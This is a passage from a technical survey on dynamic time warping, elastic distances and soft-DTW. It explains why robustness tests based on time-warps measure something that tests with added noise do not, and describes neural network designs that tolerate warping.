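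A band also reduces computation. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (Lemire, 2008) gives a tenth of the series length as a typical value of w. For two series of 1,000 samples, that leaves about 191,000 of the million cells to compute. Keogh and Ratanamahatana consider this saving secondary and say the band's main purpose is to prevent absurd alignments.

Sakoe and Chiba also limited the local speed. A band of 108 milliseconds still allows a brief transition between two sounds to match an entire steady vowel if the two are similar. Their slope constraint requires the path to take at least n diagonal steps after m consecutive steps along one axis. With m = n = 1, the path can advance at most two samples in one series for every sample in the other, so the local speed stays between one half and two. Gütig and Sompolinsky give the same range for natural speech.

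It also gave the fewest errors in the NEC tests on 50 Japanese place names, which included near-rhymes such as Hyogo and Kyoto, while a stricter limit made recognition worse. On ten digits, the better of the two versions of the algorithm did equally well without any slope constraint. According to Sakoe and Chiba, this is because the digits sound so different that even a very flexible alignment does not confuse them. How much warping a classifier can safely ignore therefore depends on how similar its classes are, and so must the amount of warping used in a robustness test.

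### The Keogh lower bound

Someone searching a large collection for the series nearest to y does not need the exact DTW cost of every candidate. If a quick calculation proves that a candidate's cost must be higher than the best found so far, the search can skip it. Keogh and Ratanamahatana's bound does this with two envelopes around y:

Uᵢ = the largest yⱼ with |i − j| ≤ w, and Lᵢ = the smallest yⱼ with |i − j| ≤ w.

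Every allowed path matches xᵢ with at least one sample of y inside the band, and that sample lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. The match therefore adds at least (xᵢ − Uᵢ)² if xᵢ is above Uᵢ, at least (Lᵢ − xᵢ)² if xᵢ is below Lᵢ, and possibly nothing if xᵢ lies between them. Matches for different i are different pairs on the path, so the sum of these minimums cannot exceed the DTW cost.

For y = (0, 0, 3, 1) and w = 1, the upper envelope is (0, 3, 3, 3) and the lower envelope is (0, 0, 0, 1). The candidate z = (2, 5, 1, 0) is 2 above the upper envelope at the first two samples, inside the envelope at the third and 1 below it at the fourth, so the bound is 4 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 9. Filling in the table gives a true cost of 13 within the band, and the diagonal path has a cost of 34. The bound is lower than the true cost because it matches each sample of z to its closest partner without requiring the matches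 to form a warping path.

Computing the bound takes time proportional to the length of the series, and on several datasets it has eliminated more than 90% of the full DTW computations. A wider band moves the envelopes further apart, which weakens the bound. Lemire adds a second pass that measures how far y lies from the envelope of the clipped candidate. This made searches two to three times faster on random walks and shape outlines. *Fortifying Time Series* uses the original bound to derive its robustness certificates.

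### Where DTW fails as a distance

In the table above, two different series have a DTW distance of zero. The engineers wanted this for a pure delay, but it also happens with Y = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and Z = (0, 1, 1, 1, 0). All three ones in Z can match the single one in Y, so a click and a sustained tone have a distance of zero.

These two series also break the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Let X be five zeros. Warping can't reduce the distance to a constant series, so the distance from X to Y is 1 and the distance from X to Z is √3 (about 1.73). But the distance from X to Z by way of Y is only 1 + 0 = 1. Lemire, who constructed this family of examples, shows that a longer plateau can make the discrepancy arbitrarily large.

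How often the triangle inequality fails depends on the data. Lemire reports that earlier researchers found no violation in about 15 million triples of voice recordings. In Lemire's own experiment with series of 100 samples, white noise produced no violations in 100,000 triples, but 15% of the random-walk triples violated the inequality when the differences were squared. With squared differences and a band of w, the direct distance is always at most √(2w + 1) times the distance by way of a third series. The five-sample example reaches this limit, which is √3 for w = 1. The ordinary triangle inequality holds if a path is measured by its largest single difference instead of a sum.

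DTW does not penalize warping inside the band. Suppose two recordings of 100 samples are flat except for a click of height 1, at sample 10 in one and sample 60 in the other. With w = 50, the DTW cost is 0, the same as if the clicks were one sample apart. With w = 49, the clicks can no longer be matched, and the cost is 2. A small DTW cost therefore means that the values agree closely after alignment, but the timing may have shifted by anything up to the full width of the band.

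Also, not every time-warp has a DTW cost of zero, because DTW matches only whole samples, whereas a warp usually reads between them. The half-sample warp that turned [0, 2, 4, 0] into [0, 3, 2, 0] has a DTW cost of 5, the same as the plain diagonal, so alignment doesn't lower the cost. Finer sampling reduces this error.

DTW also offers no protection against corrupted values, because it must match every sample to at least one sample in the other series. Toller, Geiger and Kern (2019), in *A Formally Robust Time Series Distance Metric*, replaced 5% of the samples in a series with infinite values and tested whether the original was still closer to this corrupted copy than to series of other classes. Neither DTW nor the ℓ2 distance met this condition on any of 83 datasets.

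### Jain's correction

Researchers often describe DTW as warping-invariant. Jain (2019), in *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant*, shows that it is not, and admits having implied the opposite in earlier work. The counterexample needs only three short series. Let x = (0, 1), let x′ = (0, 1, 1) be the same series with its last value held for one more step, and let y = (0, 2). The DTW cost between x and x′ is zero, so the two ought to be equally far from y. But

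- from x to y, the cost is (0 − 0)² + (1 − 2)² = 1
- from x′ to y, the cost is (0 − 0)² + (1 − 2)² + (1 − 2)² = 2.

The held value counts twice because each of its samples needs a match. This is still true when both series are stretched in the same way, since (0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2) also have a cost of 2. DTW can discount a difference in timing, but a difference in height adds more to the cost the longer it lasts.

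Jain proves that repeating samples never brings a series closer to any other series. This puts slow templates at a disadvantage in nearest-neighbour classification. If one class has a fast template and another has a slow one, slowing the slow template further by repeating samples can lose it matches but never gain it any, even though the DTW distance between the two versions is zero.

Deleting consecutive repeats before computing DTW corrects this. Both x and x′ become (0, 1), and both are at a distance of 1 from y. Jain proves that stretching either series by repeating samples does not change the resulting distance, and that the distance is zero only for series that differ by such stretching. For a pair of recordings of kitchen appliances, deleting repeats shortened one from 720 samples to 25 and the other from 720 to 35, reduced the distance from 73.2 to 49.1, and made the computation almost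 600 times faster.

Across the 85 datasets that Jain examined, 67.8% of the series contained repeats. Deleting them had practically no effect on the overall accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification. Ordinary DTW was more accurate by at least one percentage point on only four of the 83 datasets in that test, and by 2.5 points at most. The lack of invariance is a defect of the definition, but it rarely reduces accuracy much on these benchmarks.

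The correction depends on exact repeats. In (0, 1, 1.01, 1, 0) no two neighbours are equal, so nothing is deleted, and the series is 1.74 from the single sample (0). But (0, 1, 0) is only 1 from (0) and 0.01 from the longer series, so noise of 0.01 is enough to make the triangle inequality fail again.

### Soft-DTW

A network that outputs a time series, such as a forecaster, could use DTW as its loss function, so that a correct shape arriving slightly late would add only a little to the loss. However, training needs gradients, and because the DTW recursion takes a minimum, the gradient jumps when a small change in the output gives a different path the smallest total distance.

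Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replace the minimum with a smooth version. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2024), which uses soft-DTW as a training loss, writes it as

minᵝ(a₁, …, aₙ) = −β log(e^(−a₁/β) + … + e^(−aₙ/β)).

The number β controls the smoothing. For costs of 1 and 2, the soft minimum is 0.69 at β = 1 and almost exactly 1 at β = 0.1. As β approaches 0, soft-DTW becomes DTW.

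Every path now contributes to the result, and those with the lowest cost contribute most. With only two paths, of costs 1 and 2, the weights at β = 1 would be 73% and 27%. Adding up the weights of all the paths through the pair (i, j) gives a number Aᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, which indicates how strongly the two samples match. The gradient with respect to xᵢ is then the sum over j of 2(xᵢ − yⱼ)Aᵢⱼ, so each sample moves towards a weighted average of its partners. Computing the value and the gradient takes quadratic time, as DTW does, and quadratic memory, whereas DTW's value alone needs only linear memory.

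Smoothing creates a new difficulty. Between four zeros and another four zeros, all 63 paths cost nothing, and soft-DTW returns −β log 63, or about −4.1 at β = 1. Identical series should have a distance of zero, and no distance should be negative. *Soft-MSM* (2026) describes a repair that Blondel and colleagues proposed in 2021, which subtracts half of each series' soft-DTW value with itself:

D(x, y) = soft-DTW(x, y) − ½ soft-DTW(x, x) − ½ soft-DTW(y, y).

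This quantity is never negative, and it is zero when x = y.

### The elastic distance

In functional data analysis, the obvious counterpart of DTW is to search for the γ that minimises ∫(x₁(t) − x₂(γ(t)))² dt. However, this distance can be close to zero even for curves with very different shapes. Let x₁ be a flat line at zero and x₂ a single bump of height 1. The warp can move slowly through the flat parts of x₂ and so quickly through the bump that the bump adds almost nothing to the integral, which can therefore be made arbitrarily small. Warping the flat line instead leaves it unchanged, and the distance stays large, so the result also depends on which curve one warps. *Shape-Preserving Prediction for Stationary Functional Time Series* (2019) calls excessive alignment of this kind over-registration.

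What is missing is a distance that stays the same when both curves undergo the same warp, a requirement that *Joint Registration and Conformal Prediction for Partially Observed Functional Data* (2025) states as d(x₁, x₂) = d(x₁(γ), x₂(γ)). Anuj Srivastava and colleagues met it in *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric* (2011). They extended the Fisher–Rao metric, a way of measuring distances between probability densities, to curves in general. Its formula is awkward to use directly, but it becomes the ordinary ℓ2 distance for curves if one first replaces each curve with its square-root velocity:

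q(t) = sign(x′(t)) · √|x′(t)|.

The square root is there for a precise reason. Warping a curve multiplies its slope by the local speed, so the slope of x(γ(t)) is x′(γ(t))γ′(t), and its square-root velocity is q(γ(t))√γ′(t). If both curves undergo the warp, the squared distance between them becomes

∫ (q₁(γ(t)) − q₂(γ(t)))² γ′(t) dt = ∫ (q₁(s) − q₂(s))² ds,

because γ′(t) dt is exactly the original time ds that passes during dt. The warp has cancelled out. With the values themselves, the integral would contain no factor γ′, and slow stretches would count too much. With plain slopes it would contain γ′², and fast stretches would count too much. Only the square root of the slope leaves exactly one factor.

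The elastic distance is the smallest value of ‖q₁ − q₂(γ)√γ′‖ over all warps γ with fixed endpoints. For the flat line and the bump, q₁ is zero, and the squared distance is the bump's total rise and fall, 1 + 1 = 2, whatever the warp. Moving through the bump quickly therefore no longer reduces the distance. The bump's duration doesn't matter, whereas with DTW a sustained tone is further from silence than a click. The triangle inequality holds because applying the same warp to two curves doesn't change the distance between them, so one can apply the alignment between the second and third curves to the first pair as well. Software finds γ by dynamic programming on a grid, much as DTW does.

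The method yields two distances, whereas DTW yields one. *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022) distinguishes the amplitude distance, the difference in height left after the best alignment, from the phase distance, the amount of warping the alignment needed. The usual formula for the phase distance is arccos ∫√γ′(t) dt, with the recording's length set to 1. It is zero when the speed γ′ is 1 throughout. For Martinez Lopez's warp, which runs at a speed of 0.625 for 0.8 seconds and at 2.5 for 0.2 seconds, the integral is 0.949 and the phase distance is 0.32. The inverse warp has exactly the same phase distance, although its largest deviation from normal speed is 0.6 instead of 1.5. The integral averages over the whole recording, so a very short burst of extreme speed hardly affects it.

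With both lengths set to 1, speech played at an even half speed has a phase distance of zero from the original, so a tester who cares about tempo has to record the tempo separately. A constant offset also adds nothing to the distance, because it does not change the slope.

The main practical weakness of the elastic distance is its sensitivity to noise. A recording of 1,000 samples that alternates between 0.01 and −0.01 changes by 0.02 at each step, or about 20 in total, so its elastic distance from a flat line is √20, or about 4.5. The bump of height 1 is only 1.4 from the flat line. DTW reverses the order, putting the alternating signal 0.3 from the flat line and a triangular bump of height 1 that lasts 100 samples almost 6 away. Noisy recordings therefore need smoothing before an elastic distance is informative, and the amount of smoothing affects the result.

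## Why warping tests something that added noise does not

The argument for testing networks with time-warps has three premises:

1. The timing of signals varies in use.
2. Moderate changes in timing leave the right answer unchanged.
3. A network that withstands small added noise may still fail when the timing changes.

If all three premises hold, a network can pass every noise test and still give wrong answers on ordinary inputs. Mathematics mostly settles the third premise, but the first two depend on the application.

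### How a warp changes the samples

Subtracting the original signal from its warped copy shows what a warp does to each value. If the displacement τ is small, the difference is roughly the displacement times the slope of the signal:

x(t + τ) − x(t) ≈ τ · x′(t).

A warp changes a signal a great deal where it is steep and not at all where it is flat, whereas ordinary noise is equally large in both places. Suppose a heart trace climbs by 1 millivolt in 20 milliseconds during a beat and drifts by 0.1 millivolts in 100 milliseconds between beats. Shifting the trace by 5 milliseconds changes the steep part by 0.25 millivolts and the gentle part by only 0.005 millivolts.

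The slope also depends on frequency. When a one-second sine wave plays 1% faster, so that γ(t) = 1.01t, the displacement grows steadily from zero to 10 milliseconds. The table gives the ℓ2 norm of the resulting change divided by that of the wave.

| Cycles in the second | Final displacement, in cycles | Relative ℓ2 change | Estimate from τ · x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
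| 30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

For a wave with f cycles, the relative change is very nearly √(2 − 2 sin(φ)/φ), where φ = 0.02πf. At 5 cycles, each cycle lasts 200 milliseconds, so a displacement of 10 milliseconds changes the wave little. At 50 cycles, each lasts 20 milliseconds, so by the end of the second the peaks of the copy line up with the troughs of the original. The slope estimate is then too high, because the slope at one moment is a poor predictor of the signal half a cycle later.

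1.41 is √2, which is also the relative distance between two unrelated signals of equal energy, because their squared sizes add. Measured sample by sample, playing a steady hum 1% faster changes it as much as replacing it with an unrelated sound of equal energy. Even at 5 cycles, the largest single difference is 0.31 for a wave of height 1, while Ismail Fawaz and colleagues limited their attacks to 0.1.

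*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* gives a different reason why noise tests miss warps: noise alters each sample independently, whereas a warp alters neighbouring samples together. This explains why random noise misses warps, but not why worst-case tests do. A delay lowers every sample on the way up to a peak and raises every sample on the way down, and independent errors almost never line up like that. In a signal of 1,000 samples, the part of random noise that follows any one chosen pattern is typically about 3% of the noise's total size. Worst-case tests cover an ℓp ball, which contains every pattern of change that is small enough, coordinated or not. Most warps lie outside the ball because they are too large.

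### The Fourier spectrum

A classifier does not avoid the problem by working with frequencies instead of samples. The Fourier transform expresses a signal as a sum of sine waves, and its magnitudes give the strength of each frequency. A slight change of speed can alter these magnitudes completely. Delaying the whole signal leaves them unchanged, and with the usual scaling, the total change from added noise never exceeds the noise's ℓ2 size.

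Andén and Mallat explain this with a harmonic sound, whose energy lies in narrow peaks at multiples of a base frequency. If the base frequency is 100 hertz and each peak is 10 hertz wide, playing the sound 1% faster moves the first peak by 1 hertz, so it still overlaps almost entirely with its old position. The tenth peak, at 1,000 hertz, moves by 10 hertz, its full width. Above that, the old and new peaks no longer overlap, so the two spectra have almost nothing in common when compared frequency by frequency.

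Andén and Mallat call a representation Φ stable if a constant C exists such that, for every signal and every warp with a local speed between 0 and 2,

‖Φ(x(γ)) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · max |τ′| · ‖x‖.

A very small speed change must then have a very small effect. Fourier magnitudes fail this condition for every C, because even a tiny speed change moves the spectral peaks of a signal by more than their width if the signal's frequency is high enough. Mallat illustrates this with a short burst of oscillation whose speed changes by 10%. The C it would require grows in proportion to the burst's frequency. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) describes the same instability in images, where even a slight magnification can cause arbitrarily large changes in the magnitudes at high frequencies. The autocorrelation, which compares a signal with delayed copies of itself, has this weakness too, because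 it contains the same information as the squared magnitudes.

Fourier magnitudes are thus robust to noise but not to warps. The usual remedy is to average them over frequency bands that widen as the frequency rises, so that a 1% speed change moves energy by the same small fraction of a band at every frequency. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (2026) attributes the instability to bands of fixed width and recommends widths comparable to the centre frequency. Averaging discards detail, but scattering representations recover some of it.

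### Why a larger ball is no substitute

An ℓp ball large enough to contain ordinary warps would also contain signals that belong to other classes.

The simplest such signal is silence, a flat line at zero, which is at a relative ℓ2 distance of 1 from every signal. Running the sine wave with 30 cycles 1% faster moves it that far, as does running the one with 5 cycles about 6% faster. People's speeds when reading aloud differ by more than that. A ball that contains such a warp also contains silence, so a classifier that gave every signal in the ball the same label would be useless because it would label silence as a spoken word.

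The same conflict appears in real data. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) examined WISDM, a collection of phone accelerometer recordings of activities such as walking and jogging. Some recordings of different activities were within an ℓ2 distance of 2 of each other. Yet two standard noise attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (a close relative of the basic iterative method), needed a limit of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the recordings. Noise of that size can make a recording identical to a genuine recording of another activity, and a network that changes its answer in that case may be right.

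This holds whether the attacks' limit is in ℓ2 or ℓ∞, because two signals within an ℓ2 distance of 2 also differ by at most 2 at every sample. However, the comparison covers only the closest pairs, some of which may be ambiguous or mislabelled. It also concerns noise attacks rather than warps, and shows that the ball is already too large for some recordings before a tester enlarges it to allow for changes in timing.

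*TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) measured how far noise attacks push a signal towards another class. They attacked recurrent networks on ten public datasets and computed a "camouflage coefficient" for each altered signal. This is the signal's distance from the average of its original class divided by its distance from the average of the class the network chose, each scaled by the spread of that class. A value above 1 means the signal is now closer, on this scale, to the "wrong" class, so the network's answer is no longer surprising.

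The coefficient averaged 1.08 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.99 for projected gradient descent, so both left the typical signal about halfway between the two classes. It averaged 0.81 for Wang and colleagues' attack, which was designed to keep it low. The coefficient is only a rough guide because it depends on sample-by-sample averages, which can mislead when the members of a class differ in timing, as children's growth curves do.

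### Whether robustness to noise carries over

Even if noise tests don't include warps, training a network to resist noise might still make it resist warps. There is a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. If gᵢ is the gradient of a network's output with respect to sample i, a small warp changes that output by roughly

Σ gᵢ · x′ᵢ · τᵢ.

A warp therefore has the largest effect where the signal is steep and the network is sensitive. Training against noise tends to shrink the gradients, which also shrinks the response to small warps. The formula is unreliable for larger displacements because the network's gradient and the signal's slope both change as the displacement grows.

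*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) used the two-dimensional version of this formula to attack image classifiers by moving pixels instead of adding noise. On two standard networks for photographs, the attack succeeded on 98.9% and 99.8% of the images that the networks had classified correctly. The deformations were too slight to notice, with the largest movement in an image averaging about 0.6 pixels. But the largest change at any pixel averaged about 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, roughly 25 times the usual limit for noise attacks on photographs.

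But the same work contains the best evidence against the third premise. Alaifari and colleagues trained two networks for handwritten digits on noise attacks, which cut the success rate of deformations from more than 99% for both networks to 6.7% and 20.4%. Training on deformations protected the networks less well against deformations, which still had success rates of 54.2% and 45.1%, and noise attacks then succeeded every time.

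This may not apply to most time series. Nearly every pixel in these digit images is black or white, so a network can learn to ignore large changes in brightness. In a sensor record, small differences in value often matter. The attack may have missed some harmful deformations, as any gradient-based attack can.

Other results suggest that robustness to noise and robustness to warping are separate, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021) measures how much the output of image networks changes under random noise and random smooth deformations. Larger training sets always made the networks more sensitive to noise, but sensitivity to deformations rose or fell depending on the network and the images.

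Experiments on time series support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Belkhouja and colleagues trained networks on several kinds of noise attack, then attacked the networks with signals chosen for their low DTW cost. Most of these attacks succeeded, but they changed values as well as timing, and the search was designed to favour signals far from the original in ℓ2 distance. The training data probably didn't include such large changes, so timing alone may not explain the failures.

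*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting error on clean inputs with error under eight simulated sensor faults. On two datasets, faults in the recorded values, especially noise, did the most damage, and training on noise attacks reduced that damage. On a third, road-traffic dataset, missing or frozen readings did the most damage, and the same training made the forecasters relatively more fragile. Resistance to noise did not extend to a fault with a different structure, although this result does not isolate the effect of timing.

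### When timing carries the answer

A change is label-preserving if it leaves the correct answer the same. Whether a warp does this depends on the labels, but papers that test warps often assume it does. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* describes warps of audio as natural variations that should not affect a network's prediction, and also applies them to heart recordings.

In speech, some consonants differ mainly in timing. In "bear", the vocal cords begin to vibrate almost as soon as the lips open, while in "pear" they start later. This delay is called the voice onset time. For many English speakers, a delay of 20 milliseconds sounds like "b" and one of 40 milliseconds like "p". A warp that halves the speed only during this delay can therefore turn "bear" into "pear". It moves the vowel by 20 milliseconds, far less than the 108 milliseconds that Sakoe and Chiba allowed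 in their tests on spoken digits.

Slowing the whole word to half speed also doubles the delay, yet listeners usually still hear the same word. Gütig and Sompolinsky note that people judge the duration of such cues relative to the rate of speech. So a large but even warp can be harmless while a small local one is not. A limit on displacement alone would allow only the harmful one, and a limit on local speed wouldn't separate them because both reach half speed. The tester also needs to limit how abruptly the speed changes.

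Many diagnoses made from heart recordings depend on durations. Doctors conventionally call a resting rate below 60 beats a minute slow. The average resting rate in the wrist-tracker data was 65, and slowing a recording with that rate by 10% lowers it to 58.5. The same slowdown lengthens the delay between the start of activity in the upper chambers and the start in the lower ones from, for example, 190 milliseconds to 211. The usual upper limit is 200, so the warped recording shows a sign of disease that the original did not.

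Uneven warps are even riskier when the label is a rhythm disorder. Irregular gaps between beats are a defining sign of atrial fibrillation. If a healthy heart beats every 0.8 seconds, a warp whose local speed varies between 0.8 and 1.2 times normal can produce gaps anywhere from 0.67 to 1 second. A warp with a Gaussian bump can imitate a premature beat, which is also a common label. Both warps may be acceptable for a classifier that uses only the shape of single beats. But a low DTW distance is weak evidence that the label has stayed the same in the AtrialFibrillation dataset, which Belkhouja and colleagues include in their main experiments.

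Sometimes the correct answer depends on the frequency itself. Neighbouring notes on a piano differ by about 6% in frequency, so playing a recording 6% faster turns each note into the next one up. Belkhouja and colleagues give a signal and its Doppler-shifted version as an example of two signals that should count as similar, but a police radar uses the Doppler shift to measure a car's speed. According to Andén and Mallat, how much frequency shift to tolerate depends on the task. Recognising speech sounds from any speaker requires some tolerance, while identifying the speaker requires keeping the frequencies precise.

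Benchmark results also suggest that the amount of harmless warping varies between tasks. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) lists the accuracy of DTW classifiers with and without a limit on warping. On PowerCons, where the task is to tell whether a household's electricity use over a day comes from the warm or the cold half of the year, accuracy was 92.2% with the limit and 87.8% without it. The time of day at which people use electricity is probably informative, and unlimited warping discards it. On TwoLeadECG, where the task is to tell which of two electrodes recorded a heartbeat, accuracy was 86.8% with the limit and 90.4% without it. These figures describe DTW rather than neural networks, and unlimited DTW can also lose accuracy through absurd alignments, but a tester can still use them as a quick first indication of how much timing matters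 to the labels.

### When the output should change too

A classifier should usually be invariant to warping, meaning that its output stays the same when its input is warped. A network that detects when events occur should instead be equivariant, meaning that its output undergoes the same warp as its input. For example, if a detector marks a heartbeat five seconds into a recording, it should mark that beat at four seconds when the recording is played at 1.25 times speed.

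Forecasting is similar, except that the warp must continue beyond the end of the input. If a machine slows to half speed and stays there, its next six seconds will look like the next three seconds of the original signal, stretched to twice their length. A tester who scores the network against the unstretched continuation would mark a correct forecast as wrong.

The right forecast also depends on why the timing changed. Windmann and colleagues distort the recorded history but leave the target alone, because in their scenarios the sensor has failed and the physical process has not changed. If a faulty recorder makes a day's temperatures appear to last 30 hours, tomorrow will still last 24. If the process itself had slowed, the correct forecast from the same record would be slower too. The input alone may not show which happened, so the tester has to decide before measuring any errors.

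### Whether test warps resemble real ones

The first premise is plausible in general, since speech, heartbeats and walking all vary in speed, often by large factors. But a test also needs warps like those the network will encounter, and researchers often choose warps for convenience.

Windmann and colleagues based several of their value faults on published measurements. For example, their range for weakened signals draws on aerospace sensors that recorded 0.3 to 0.7 times the true value. They had no such measurements for the strength of their timing faults, and they describe the limits as settings for a stress test, not estimates of what happens in practice. At full strength, half of the input window runs at 0.2 or 10 times normal speed, far outside the range of natural speech.

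At full strength, the fast version contains little warping. Each input covers 96 hours, and the fault replaces 48 consecutive hourly readings, which would need 480 hours of data at ten times normal speed. The software runs out of data after at most nine readings and fills the other 39 or more with the last value, much like a stuck sensor. In the slow version, the 48 readings cover fewer than ten hours of the original record, and the data then jumps ahead by about 39 hours to realign with it. A failing clock might cause this jump, but a slow speaker would not. Windmann and colleagues ran a separate analysis with a local warp that keeps both ends of the window fixed.

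Smooth mathematical families avoid such jumps but can be too simple. Uniform rescaling, for example, can't reproduce the uneven timing differences between the two recordings of "eight". *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* uses one fixed pattern of displacements at a time and varies only its strength. The paper acknowledges that this can leave out patterns whose parts vary separately. A network could withstand one sinusoidal warp at every strength and still fail when a speaker lengthens a single pause.

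A tester can avoid some of this guesswork by using dynamic time warping (DTW) to align pairs of real recordings with the same label, then using the resulting warping functions in the test. These would also show which sizes and shapes of warp are common. The tester would need to check the alignments, because DTW also warps signals to reduce differences unrelated to timing, such as noise.

### What noise tests do well

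Noise tests model a real problem, since every sensor makes errors. *SynTSBench* (2025) adds noise to artificial series to imitate measurement errors in forecasting. It covers Gaussian noise and several other kinds, including some with occasional extreme values, and the strongest noise has ten times the power of the signal. For a model that forecasts from a cheap sensor's readings, a noise test may well be more useful than a warping test.

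Noise can also do more harm than bad timing. In a detailed analysis of one electricity transformer dataset, Windmann and colleagues tested seven forecasters in four settings each. The most damaging fault was always noise, a weakened signal, or missing or frozen readings, never one of the two timing faults, even though these used extreme speeds. However, the timing faults changed only half of the window and often left intact the most recent readings, which forecasters tend to rely on.

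Some systems give little reason to test warps. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied networks for detecting early signs of failure in reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. After talking to experts, they chose to test random noise, a slow drift, missing data and a change of scale, but no warps. This seems reasonable, because their software first converts each recording into a histogram of jumps in friction. The histogram records the sizes of the jumps but not their timing, so moderate warps should have little effect on it.

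Longuet and colleagues set the strength of most disturbances by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the signal with the power of the change. This ratio works well for noise but would be a poor guide for warps. They tested noise down to a ratio of 35 decibels, at which the change is about 1.8% of the signal's ℓ2 norm. For the sine wave with 5 cycles, a speed change of only 0.1% would reach the same limit.

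A noise test is also much easier to specify. One number, ε, sets a range of allowed values for each sample, and most verification tools accept this kind of input. A warp test needs a family of warping functions, limits on their size, rules for the endpoints and a method of interpolation, and each choice can affect the result.

Finally, a noise certificate does cover some warps. Displacing a signal by τ never changes a value by more than |τ| times the signal's steepest slope. A proof for an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε therefore also covers every warp whose displacement stays below

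ε / max |x′|.

For a sine wave of height 1 and an ε of 0.1, this limit is 1.6% of a cycle, or 3.2 milliseconds at 5 cycles a second and 0.32 milliseconds at 50. A sensor clock that runs slow by 50 parts per million drifts by 0.5 milliseconds in a ten-second recording. The certificate covers this drift at 5 cycles a second but not at 50. Speaking 10% more slowly shifts the end of a one-second word by about a tenth of a second, far beyond both limits.

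## Networks designed to tolerate warps

A proof of robustness to small noise covers only tiny changes in timing, so networks for ordinary speech or heartbeats need another source of tolerance. They can be trained on warped copies of the data or designed to tolerate warps. Some designs adjust the rate of the network's updates to the signal, some correct the timing before classification, and others compute features that change little under a warp.

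### Measuring distance instead of time

Sun, Chen and Lee (1992), in *Time Warping Invariant Neural Networks*, start from a geometric fact. If one plots a two-channel signal as a moving point, with one channel on each axis, the point traces a curve. A warp changes how fast the point travels along the curve but leaves the curve as it was. Their recurrent network therefore measures progress by the distance the signal has covered:

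h(t+1) = h(t) + ‖x(t+1) − x(t)‖ · F(h(t), x(t)),

where h is the hidden state and F is a nonlinear function with trainable weights. When the signal changes a lot between two samples, the state moves a lot. When the signal stands still, so does the state.

The one-channel signal (0, 1, 3) has two steps, which cover distances of 1 and 2. Repeating every sample gives (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3), with distances 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0. The three zero-distance steps do not change the state, and the other two updates are the same as before, so the network ends in exactly the same state. If a slower recording contains intermediate values instead of repeats, the network takes more and smaller steps, and the match is only approximate. In the limit of very fine sampling, the update becomes dh/dL = F(h, x), where L is the distance covered so far. This equation does not contain time, so the speed of the signal cannot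 affect the result.

Sun and colleagues tested the network on three families of looping curves in the plane. A random parameter distorted each curve, and the points along it were unevenly spaced. The training curves had 60 points on average. With only four state units, the trained network correctly classified hundreds of new curves that had between 20 and 200 points. A time-delay network, an early form of convolutional network, still had an error rate of 70% after three days of training, compared with 67% for random guessing among three classes.

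The network made some errors on curves sampled at fewer than 20 points or more than 200. One family of curves has four loops, so 20 points leave only five for each loop. The errors above 200 are more surprising, because finer sampling should bring the network closer to its continuous equation. They probably occurred because training had fitted the weights to coarser steps.

The test curves came from formulas, so they had no noise, unlike recordings from real sensors. Noise adds false distance, as it does with the elastic distance, and a slower recording accumulates more of it because it has more samples. This brings back the dependence on speed. Smoothing the signal first would help.

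### How a warp becomes a gate

Tallec and Ollivier leave the network's clock to training. Their derivation begins with a plain recurrent network:

h(t+1) = tanh(W·x(t) + U·h(t) + b).

They treat this update as one step, of length 1, of a continuous equation:

h′(t) = tanh(W·x(t) + U·h(t) + b) − h(t).

The state moves towards the tanh term at a rate equal to the difference between them. Replacing h′(t) with h(t+1) − h(t) recovers the plain network.

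Now suppose that the input is the warped signal x(γ(t)). A network that handles it correctly should pass through the same states as before, at the warped times. Its state H(t) should therefore equal h(γ(t)). By the chain rule, H′(t) = γ′(t) · h′(γ(t)), and so

H′(t) = γ′(t) · [tanh(W·x(γ(t)) + U·H(t) + b) − H(t)].

The weights W, U and b are the same as before. The only new element is the factor γ′(t), the local speed. At half speed, the state must move towards its target half as fast.

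If the speed is a constant α, one step of this equation is

H(t+1) = α · tanh(W·x + U·H(t) + b) + (1 − α) · H(t).

A leaky network replaces only a fraction α of its state at each step, so its memory lasts for about 1/α steps. Adjusting α allows leaky networks as a class to follow a change of speed, which plain networks as a class cannot do because they have no such parameter.

An uneven warp needs a factor, γ′, that varies over time. This factor is not known in advance, so Tallec and Ollivier replace it with g(t), a learned function of the inputs and the state. A sigmoid keeps g between 0 and 1, so g acts as a gate that lets a fraction g of the new content into the state and keeps a fraction 1 − g of the old content. Giving each unit its own gate lets units follow different time scales.

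The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has nearly the same update. Its input gate corresponds to g and its forget gate to 1 − g, although an LSTM trains the two separately, so they need not add up to 1. It also has an output gate, which the derivation does not produce. Researchers introduced these gates to help networks remember over many steps, but part of the design also follows from requiring a network to tolerate warps.

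Moving from continuous to discrete time limits the result. Suppose the target stays at 1 and the state starts at 0. After one unit of time, the continuous equation has covered 63% of the gap, and ten steps of a leaky network with α = 0.1 cover 65%. With α = 2, which would represent double speed, the state overshoots the target, jumping to 2 and then back to 0, so the formula no longer approximates the continuous equation. A sigmoid gate also cannot exceed 1. Tallec and Ollivier therefore claim invariance only for warps that stretch time.

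### The repeated-character experiment

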